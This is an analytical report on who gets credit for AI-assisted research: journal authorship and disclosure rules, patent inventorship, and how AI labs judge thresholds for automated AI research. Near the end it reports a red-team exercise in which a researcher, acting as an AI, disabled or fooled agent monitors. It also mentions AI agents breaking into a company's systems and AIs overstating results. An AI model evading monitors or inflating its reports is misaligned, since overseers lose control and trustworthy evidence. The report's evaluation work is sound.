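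Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a study from October, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written one. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anyone looking for traces of the pair's drafts would therefore have to examine both.

Buckmaster says he is not accusing anyone. Bubeck, who took part in the calls for OpenAI, has called the allegations about his own conduct "false and inflammatory". The organisation behind the prize said that the problem appears to be solved but that judging the solution will take time.

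The question of the drafts still appears to be open in December 2026, though Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed a result that goes beyond OpenAI's from September. Their 79-page paper, posted on 20 November, claims blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. As of late November, nobody outside the team had reported checking it, and the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

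### Where recombination ends and discovery begins

Human researchers also build on other people's work. Buckmaster says his own approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa should be eligible for a Fields Medal (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*). Using their approach doesn't mean that Buckmaster and Alpöge discovered nothing.

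A person can earn credit for a discovery just by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, and that a separate set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. If Swanson made a discovery, it is hard to deny that an AI makes one when it combines two papers nobody had combined before.

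Patent law has a usable test for this. A combination of known parts can count as an invention unless it would have been obvious to an ordinary specialist who knew them. The GPT-5 claim fails this test because each answer was already in a paper. The co-scientist's result does better, because a group of specialists had known the parts for some time without seeing the combination.

Some results owe more to persistence than to a new idea. OpenAI's October proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports the physicist Edward Witten's view that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On that view, the AI made a large contribution by doing an enormous amount of skilled work, but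 a person had found the approach.

A combination of ideas looks more obvious once you have seen it, so any test of obviousness should question specialists before they see the answer. For the invented project, that would mean giving a few people who train language models everything the agent had read, including the two ideas that had nearly worked, and asking what they would try next. If most of them suggest the combination, it was the obvious next step, whoever proposed it first.

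## Authorship, credit and disclosure

A paper on the invented project can list the two researchers as authors, whoever first thought of the winning combination. Almost no journal would let it list the agent, although the agent proposed a method for every attempt and wrote all the new code. Readers therefore have to learn about the agent's part from the disclosure statement, where authors describe how they used AI.

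### What publishers require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should not list a chatbot as an author or cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Both the cover letter and the paper should describe how the authors used AI, and journals may treat hiding AI use as misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and state what they used it for.

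The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has held the same position since February 2023. It expects authors to disclose AI use in collecting and analysing data as well as in writing, and holds them liable for whatever the AI produced (COPE, 2023). Its newer guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement as a ground for retracting a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

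Nature's publisher sorts AI uses by risk. Among other uses, *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) prohibits giving an AI authorship or accountability and using a language model to generate "core research reasoning without disclosure". So an AI may apparently supply a paper's central reasoning if the authors disclose it. The Science journals at first banned AI-written text, but in November 2023 they began allowing it from authors who acknowledge and explain their use of AI (*Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, Times Higher Education, 2023). They still don't accept AI authors, according to Manusights, a commercial site on journal submissions.

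Conferences mostly have the same ban. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) puts it at "almost all journals and conferences".

Most of these rules rely on authors to report their AI use truthfully. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* also lets its journals ask for an author's prompts and the AI's outputs.

The rules also let authors say very little. The researchers in the invented project could probably satisfy most of the rules by writing that they used a named AI agent to write code, run experiments and draft the text. That would be true, but readers wouldn't learn about the three hints, or that the agent thought of showing the model short texts first.

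### Why an AI can't be an author

The organisations that ban AI authors give much the same argument, which has three premises:

1. An author must answer for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.
2. Answering for it includes taking responsibility, declaring conflicts of interest and managing copyright agreements.
3. An AI can do none of these things.

The first premise conflates two conditions that people usually meet at the same time. He, Houde and Weisz (2025) note in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* that the ACM, a society for computing researchers, requires authors to make a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for the work. An AI could meet the first condition but not the second. The ban on AI authors follows from the second alone, so an AI's absence from the author list is no evidence about who did the research. Publishers can fairly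 reply that they already leave some human contributors off the author list, since a professional editor who reshapes a paper usually appears only in the acknowledgements.

Journals are also less strict with people than the second premise implies. They publish papers by researchers who died before publication and so can't answer for the work. The reply is that a living co-author can answer for it.

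To "answer for" a piece of work could mean explaining it or taking the blame if it is wrong. In a case described in *From Formulation to Articulation*, Papailiopoulos used AI agents to approximate the capacity of the deletion channel, a model of a communication line that loses some of the bits sent through it. He posed the question and steered the work, while the agents developed the arguments and drafted the paper. He wrote afterwards that he did not fully understand the proof. He can take the blame for an error, but the agents may be better than he is at explaining why parts of the proof work.

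The argument from blame is more convincing. Researchers have a reason to check their work because a retraction can damage their careers, while a model has no career to lose. Similarly, if a journal listed Claude as an author, the credit would benefit Anthropic, which could advertise it. An earlier version of Springer Nature's policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, stated that language models "do not currently satisfy" the criteria for authorship, but a more capable model would still have no career and no use for credit.

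Some researchers accept responsibility for everything but object to how they have to describe the AI. In the stellar spectroscopy case study, *AI Agents as a Research Team*, the two human authors question whether they should disclose AI systems only as tools, because their agents had done things that tools don't do. The agents challenged the magnesium result and noticed that one evaluation had scaled the data differently from the training run. The error was about 0.024 in that evaluation and 0.0037 with the matching scaling.

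The evidence for the agents' contribution is weak, though, because the account of who did what comes from a summary that the coordinating agent wrote afterwards, without the underlying conversation logs.

### A conference that required AI authors

The organisers of Agents4Science had a different objection, that a ban on AI authors gives researchers a reason to hide or minimise what the AI did. Their online conference in October 2025 required an AI as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

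Human co-authors had to choose one of four categories for each of four stages of the research: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing.

| Category | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95% human |
| B | 50–95% human |
| C | 50–95% AI |
| D | At least 95% AI |

The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, a human expert also reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

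| What the authors reported | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Category D at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Category C or D at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance. The first row is consistent with this, since about 12% of the papers in category D throughout were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. But the 12% is only about seven papers out of 59, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The second row barely differs between the two groups.

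The reviewing adds more doubt, because language models selected which papers a person would read. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5's averaged 2.30. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors might have picked only the positive results.

People reported contributing more to the hypotheses and experimental design than to the analysis and writing. This fits Anthropic's data, in which researchers rarely used Claude to generate ideas. However, the reports are hard to check, and researchers had a reason to exaggerate the AI's part because Agents4Science accepted only research that AI had mainly conducted and written. At an ordinary journal, a researcher may instead want to play down the AI's part.

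The percentages also have no common unit, so two teams that worked in the same way could choose different categories. The form has no stage for checking the result or choosing among attempts, so a person who discarded 30 bad papers before submitting one could still truthfully report category D for every stage.

The organisers ran an automatic search for every cited reference. They found no problem in 111 submissions, about 44%, and flagged at least one reference in each of the others, though some flags may be false alarms. These papers had human co-authors who could answer for them, but many apparently had not checked that the references existed. Accountability gives authors a reason to check the work, but they don't always do it.

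Authors complained that the AI systems overstated weak results and struggled to come up with new experiments. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar stage-by-stage checklist. Their version has gaps, but the advice is good because most journal statements don't separate the stages.

### Less credit for the same contribution

Authors decide what to put in a disclosure, so it matters whether they judge an AI's work as they would a colleague's. He, Houde and Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers at their own employer, IBM. Each participant imagined writing a document with a partner and rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved for 18 contributions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants an AI partner and 78 a human colleague. Nobody rated both, so participants couldn't deliberately adjust one rating to match the other.

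The researchers converted the answers to a scale on which −3 makes the participant the sole author, 0 means equal authorship and +3 makes the partner the sole author. These are some of the averages:

| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborates on the participant's ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
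| Writes about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI got less credit than the human partner for nearly every contribution. For new ideas, which matter most in research, the difference could be due to chance. An AI that wrote the whole text got significantly more credit if it did so unasked. In the last row, the AI got more credit than the human partner, but that difference could also be due to chance.

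A score of −1 corresponds to secondary authorship, so although these workers scored an AI that contributed new ideas lower than a person, they would still have made it a secondary author, which journals forbid.

Giving an AI less credit than a human for the same contribution is fair if credit is meant to reward effort. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* suggests that people may reward effort, and that they see thinking as harder work for a human. But if a credit statement is supposed to tell readers where an idea came from, the discount misleads them, because effort is irrelevant to that.

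The survey asked about imagined office writing, not real research, and about a third of participants built, designed or studied AI as part of their job. The result is good evidence that people apply different standards to AI, but a poor guide to how large the difference would be among scientists deciding on a real author list.

### How often authors disclose AI use

Disclosure of AI use seems to be rare in medical journals. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on submissions to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI, and actual use is likely higher.

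At the JAMA journals, 68% of AI disclosures were about correcting or improving language. Springer Nature's earlier policy exempted AI copy editing from disclosure, and Manusights reports the same exemption at the Science journals. With this exemption, the JAMA journals would lose most of their disclosures even if their authors used AI in the same way. Disclosure rates are therefore a poor guide to how much AI contributes to research.

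People also seem especially reluctant to admit to AI help. He, Houde and Weisz cite a study in which people writing postcards were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's, even though they didn't see themselves as authors of the AI's text. Its researchers call this the "AI ghostwriter effect". In a second experiment, 61.5% of participants thought disclosing AI involvement should be mandatory.

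IBM found a similar reluctance among its software developers, who were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant. Some told researchers they would be embarrassed if their peers knew. Justin Weisz, one of the researchers, describes a fear that disclosing AI use will overshadow people's own contributions and make them seem less skilled.

The actual harm to an author could be larger or smaller than feared. Measuring it would take an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to read the same manuscript with or without a statement about AI.

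The cost matters because authors can weigh it against the risk of being caught. If disclosure costs an author d, exposure costs L and the chance of exposure is p, a purely selfish author discloses only when

p × L > d

Suppose that disclosing AI use harms a career as much as losing a tenth of a paper, and that a retraction harms it as much as losing five papers. (Both figures are invented.) An author would then disclose if the chance of being caught hiding it were above 2%. A journal can raise that chance by asking for logs, or reduce the harm of disclosure by making detailed disclosure so routine that reviewers stop reacting to it. Harsher penalties do little if nobody checks.

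### What each kind of disclosure shows

Many journals already use the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), in which each human author claims roles such as conceptualisation, software or validation. Authors could add an AI to the same list without calling it an author. For the invented project, the agent would appear under software and the researchers under validation, but both would appear under conceptualisation, the role where readers most need to know who did what.

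IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is a questionnaire that produces a short standard statement. Users state how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. It takes little effort, but its first question is about the overall balance of work, the part nobody can measure well.

*From Formulation to Articulation* proposes five scales for describing research in information theory, but no overall figure for the AI's share. The scales cover where the question came from, how people and AI worked together, who checked the reasoning, how well the computations were checked, and who wrote the explanation.

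| Format | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary journal statement | The tool and its purpose | Who made the decisions |
| CRediT roles, with the AI added | Who took part in each kind of work | Who contributed what within a role |
| IBM's toolkit | Overall balance, kinds of AI contribution, who approved the result | Which contribution was decisive |
| Agents4Science form | AI's estimated share at four stages | What the percentages measure, who checked or selected |
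| Information theory scales | Origin, way of working and checking, separately | How many attempts failed |

The main advantage of the last format is that it records where an argument came from separately from whether it has been checked. If an AI writes a lemma and a mathematician checks it, the lemma still came from the AI, and the mathematician's checking is recorded on a separate scale. Authors can then take credit for careful checking without implying that the idea was theirs. A proof that a person wrote doesn't count as fully checked if it relies on an AI's lemma that nobody has verified.

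The proposal also applies its scales to 24 recent results. For 11, the public account was too vague to show how people and AI had worked together, and for nine it didn't establish who, if anyone, had checked the complete reasoning. All of these accounts mentioned AI, so a disclosure can still leave out most of what a reader needs.

Some disclosures are better. Vincent Tan used AI in two papers on communication channels and wrote in each that he had independently verified every statement and proof. Two other researchers disclosed that AI had produced the proof of one theorem under their high-level direction, and that they had themselves directed the investigation behind a second result in the same paper. The proposal's own disclosure is less thorough. It describes what AI did for the paper but doesn't name the systems, and ICMJE and COPE both expect authors to name them.

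### A disclosure for the invented project

The information theory scales fit the invented project fairly well:

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | F-0, human-formulated | The researchers set the goal of the same score with less computing |
| Way of working | S-2, automated search, with some S-1, interactive collaboration | The agent tested 40 methods against a scoring program, and the researchers sent three hints |
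| Checking the reasoning | A-1, checked by the authors | The researchers read the winning method's code |
| Checking the numbers | N-1, ordinary numerical evidence | The researchers reran the method |
| Explanation | T-1, AI draft revised by the authors | The agent wrote the draft and the researchers edited it |

Both of the proposal's checking scales were designed for mathematics. The higher levels of the scale for numerical results require a rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic, which a measured saving in computing can't have. Nearly every machine learning experiment would therefore be at N-1, whether its authors ran it once or five laboratories repeated it. A more useful scale for experiments would distinguish results that nobody has rerun, those the authors have rerun, and those outsiders have rerun. The invented project would be in the middle category.

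The levels also don't show where the individual ideas came from, or how many attempts failed. Authors can describe the ideas in words, taken from a decision log, and add the count of attempts. The statement might then read:

> The researchers chose the goal, wrote the scoring test and gave the task to an AI agent (name and version). The agent proposed and coded 40 methods, and this paper reports the last one. The researchers had abandoned an earlier run on the same problem. During the work they told the agent to look at the order of the training data, pointed out a bug, and suggested combining two ideas the agent had already come up with, one of which was to show the model short texts first. The researchers spent two days reading the winning method's code and rerunning it. Nobody outside the team has repeated it. The agent wrote the first draft and the researchers revised it.

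The press office and the researchers could both sign this statement, although they disagree about who made the discovery. Readers learn from it that the agent received a third hint. They can't tell whether the agent needed that hint, but they could rerun the project without it.

### Who can be an inventor

Journal editors decide authorship based on who can take responsibility for the work. Under US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and must be a person. According to R&D World, the US patent office describes conception as a mental act in which a "definite and permanent idea" forms in the inventor's mind.

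The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule. In 2019 he applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. He argued that naming himself would be false because he had not conceived either one. The patent office refused, and in April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Most other patent offices also refused. South Africa granted a patent, but without examining it in substance.

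People can still patent inventions they made with AI. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, even if the AI did most of the work. In the hypothetical project, the researchers could argue that they conceived the combination because they suggested it. An opponent could reply that "combine these two ideas" isn't a definite idea of a working method, and that the agent had thought of both parts and worked out how to join them. A dated log of the hints would then be valuable evidence.

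R&D World describes a case where it is unclear how much of the result the AI produced. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed and ran over 36,000 experiments on making proteins and cut the cost by 40% from the previous benchmark. GPT-5 proposed the key change of ingredient before it saw the paper that set the benchmark. But people had improved the ingredients and decided when to show GPT-5 that paper, and the scientist whose laboratory wrote it called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Nobody applied for a patent, so no examiner had to decide who conceived the recipe.

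Other countries have found compromises. Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler be named as the inventor "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", though Thaler objects that DABUS doesn't work by prompting. In June 2025 a Swiss court indicated that a person could qualify by supplying training data, shaping the AI's processing and recognising that the output was patentable. Under that approach, selection counts towards inventorship. The researchers in the hypothetical project would have a stronger claim than in the United States, because they supplied the data, steered the search and recognised that attempt 40 was worth keeping.

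## Using attribution to decide whether a pause threshold has been crossed

An AI company that has promised to act once AI can do AI research has to judge its whole research programme while the work is still going on, whereas journals and patent offices judge single results after the work is finished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for when to act, and each threshold depends partly on attribution.

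### The thresholds and the words that need an attribution

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, either of two conditions is enough:

1. Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
2. The pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering".

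The first condition depends on what AI could do without people across a whole company. For the second, Anthropic has to judge how fast progress would go without significant help from AI, and how much of any increase AI caused, as opposed to hiring or extra computing power.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. A year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it didn't mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach.

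| Company | Threshold | Words that need an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | The doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or a superhuman research agent | The AI causes the speed-up |
| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Progress well above historical rates, or AI that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | The use of AI results in the faster progress |

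AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster research goes with AI than it would without it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI kept it at the usual pace. The AI-attributable acceleration is 2, but the pace hasn't changed. Under its July revision, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might simply continue at that pace, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it means a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing the threshold.

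The opposite case is harder. Suppose that AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast and extra computing makes it 1.4 times as fast, for a combined 2.24 times. Neither would have doubled the pace alone, so each could be credited with the doubling, like the people and the AI in the earlier two-by-two table. Anthropic would probably have to count this as a crossing, because its wording requires only a plausible attribution. So an AI-attributable acceleration below 2 doesn't prove that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

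### What crossing a threshold would set off

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically trigger a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which include unconventional security projects and keeping logs of all critical AI development for AI systems to search for threats.

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell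 whether either situation applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before a model reaches one of its critical levels. In April 2026 it added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis of that update, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

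The 2026 proposals to slow AI development would need a trigger that rival companies or governments could check. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (Tom's Hardware). The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but thinks Anthropic understated how hard the technology will be to control. "Substantially attributable" is a poor trigger for an agreement between rivals, since each company would judge itself on evidence the others can't see.

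*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a threshold that doesn't require attribution. Development would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. The paper argues that under OpenAI's line, a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months would let about three years of progress accumulate before the line triggered. (Seven months at five times the old pace would be enough.) It also argues that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of models, or "several months".

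The AI works alone in such tests, so nobody has to divide the credit. But METR has said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two months is more than 300 working hours. A long horizon on well-defined tasks also doesn't prove that research as a whole has sped up.

### From a share of the work to a speed

Anthropic's index, on which Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, looks as if it should convert into a speed. By Amdahl's law, the rule Anthropic used to explain its review bottleneck, if AI removed a share *a* of all staff time, the work would go

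1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. For 26%, that is 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. But "leads" still leaves a person to supervise. If a fraction *s* of the time on those tasks remains as supervision, the formula becomes

1 / (1 − a × (1 − s))

If AI takes over tasks that make up 26% of staff time, and staff still spend a fifth of the original time on them, the work goes 1/(1 − 0.26 × 0.8), or 1.26 times, as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to take over tasks that make up 62.5% of staff time, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

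That figure can't be compared directly with the 26%, which is a share of tasks and not of time. To use the formula, we would have to know what share of the hours those tasks would take by hand, and nobody records that. The work would go 1.09 times as fast if they would take 10% of the hours, and 1.67 times as fast if they would take half.

The formula also treats everything below level 4 as unassisted. Suppose that 26% of staff time goes to work at level 4, 64% to work at level 3 and 10% to work at level 2, and that AI makes the level 3 work 1.25 times as fast. The relative time needed is then

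0.26 × 0.2 + 0.64 / 1.25 + 0.10 = 0.664

and the overall speed is about 1.5 times. A modest effect on the large middle category therefore adds about as much as everything Claude leads.

The gain also depends on what people do with the time the AI frees. If an AI takes over tasks that fill 26% of a 40-hour week and needs a fifth of that time back as supervision, it frees 8.3 hours. If staff use those hours for more of the same mix of research, the company's output rises by the full factor of 1.26. If they build tools to watch their agents, research output stays where it was until the tools start to help. If they find projects worth more than the old ones, 1.26 is too low.

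Computing power limits progress as well. Assume that research output depends equally on staff effort and computing, as in the formula Kwa used for coding and other work:

output = staff effort^0.5 × computing^0.5

Doubling staff effort with the same amount of computing multiplies output by √2, or about 1.4. Doubling output takes four times the effort, so AI would have to take over about 94% of staff time on the same terms, instead of the 62.5% that doubles effort.

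Anthropic's threshold is stricter still, because it covers overall progress. In its example, half of normal progress comes from bigger training runs. If those keep growing threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, instead of threefold, for overall progress to reach 81-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, or three times the usual output, which takes nine times the staff effort. But if supervision always takes a fifth of the original time, effort can never rise more than fivefold. On these assumptions, Anthropic couldn't cross the threshold by handing over more tasks. Supervision would have to fall below a ninth of the original time.

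The square roots are a guess. AI may also help researchers get more from each experiment, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

### How Anthropic judged itself

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

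The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on its best task-based tests, so the tests can't show how far the models are from the threshold. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a newer test called CoBench. It takes problems that Anthropic's staff ran into and solved in the past, and measures how many a model can trace to their root cause. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%.

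| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| "Model 2" (internal only) | 62.8% |

The test is a kind of ablation, since the model has to work out what people once worked out. But people had already identified each problem and judged it important, and all the problems turned out to have solutions. A high score could therefore overstate how well a model would do research by itself. The test also leaves out problems that Mythos Preview reliably solves, which lowers scores. Even so, Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. The 85% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, so a score of 80% would lead to disagreement about the test.

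The second piece of evidence is the trend in capabilities, which Anthropic tracks with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many tests. Its Opus models scored where earlier progress predicted, while Mythos was several months ahead. Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause that jump.

A run of jumps as large as the one to Mythos could count towards the threshold if AI caused them, but not if they came from larger training runs or a good human idea. Anthropic has the records to investigate the cause, but outsiders mostly don't.

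The definition of the threshold has also changed. In March 2025 Anthropic had a separate, lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The current threshold concerns the entire research staff. Thezvi reports that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers now think AI could replace junior employees within several months, so Anthropic could soon cross the old threshold while remaining well short of the new one.

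Anthropic describes even the doubling as a potential early warning. It worries most about progress that feeds on itself until a single year's progress is equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale.

### METR's review of the February report

The earlier judgement received a detailed outside review. In February Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests had already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

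- The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so somebody who thought the chance was 45% and somebody who thought it was zero would have given the same answer.
- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but didn't similarly question the people whose answers implied a low risk.
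- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, although Anthropic had reported that no participant believed it met the threshold.
- The title and wording told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold out.

A larger survey would also have helped. Even if the other 15 respondents were a random sample and all sincerely agreed, up to 18% of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

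METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people set the overall direction. In the invented project, this would mean that the researchers chose the goal and did little else.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Evidence from public use won't be available for a model that a company keeps to itself, like Model 2.

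Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

### Which way the errors push the trigger

Every method in this report has errors that could make a company announce a crossing too early or too late:

| Error | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|
| People pick the best of several attempts and nobody counts the others | Early |
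| The AI had already seen the answer | Early |
| An AI rates its own work too generously | Early |
| Staff overestimate how much AI speeds them up | Early |
| The log credits people with ideas that they got from another AI | Late |
| The log counts unread approvals as human decisions | Late |
| People keep the tasks that AI helps most out of a trial | Late |
| The "before AI" period already included AI help | Late |

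Hidden selection can change the verdict. Suppose a company uses a test like CoBench with a pass mark of 85%, and its model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. If people run each problem four times and count it as solved when any attempt works, the score would average 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The company would conclude that the model could replace its researchers, although the model still needed somebody to recognise the right answer.

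If nobody counts the AI help in the baseline years, the trigger fires late. Suppose AI coding tools already made progress 1.25 times as fast during the years Anthropic treats as its baseline. A trigger set at double the baseline pace would then fire only when progress reached 2.5 times the pace without AI. This error will get worse, because each year fewer people remember working without AI.

Pausing too early and pausing too late are not equally harmful. A false alarm delays a company by some months and perhaps loses it its lead, while a late pause could mean that AI is already designing its successors before safeguards are in place.

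### Who gains from a wrong answer

A company has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much of its research AI does. Crossing a threshold brings expensive security work and possibly a delay, and, as Chan and colleagues warned, it may attract government intervention. But a claim that AI does much of the research may impress investors and customers. A company that wants binding rules for the whole industry may also prefer the more alarming figure. Employees probably lean towards whatever their employer has been saying.

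The company also writes the definitions. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on a clearly dangerous model that didn't meet the written definition. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks the bar for loosening them should be much higher when a model is close to crossing a threshold.

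Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the more flexible approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expects some people to be upset that Anthropic has moved away from binding itself in advance, but points out that it has always been able to revise its policy. However, a commitment that the company can rewrite reassures outsiders only as far as they already trust the company.

People can disagree about whether even a clearly worded threshold has been crossed, as they did with OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Fortune quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if the attack didn't reach "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. A gradual speed-up in research will probably cause longer arguments than a break-in.

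Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the redactions leave out information that matters to the assessment and Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses the automated research threshold. If it wrongly concludes that no model does, it doesn't have to call in the reviewers who might have caught the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can ask for a review anyway, but thezvi notes that it didn't in August. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and staff can raise concerns anonymously.

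The evaluators should therefore be outsiders who work inside the company, where the evidence is. METR (2026) describes an early version of this, in which a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately. This matters for attribution as well as security, because a log that an agent can evade is poor evidence of who did what. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so rival companies will apparently cooperate with the same evaluator. That pilot examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside companies, not how much research they had automated.

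METR's 11-week investigation of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research came closer, despite the redactions. An embedded evaluator could go further by drawing a random sample of a month's research tasks, marking who decided what in each log, and rerunning some of the tasks without the human hints. The evaluator has to choose the sample, because letting the company choose it would bring back hidden selection.

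### One number or several conditions

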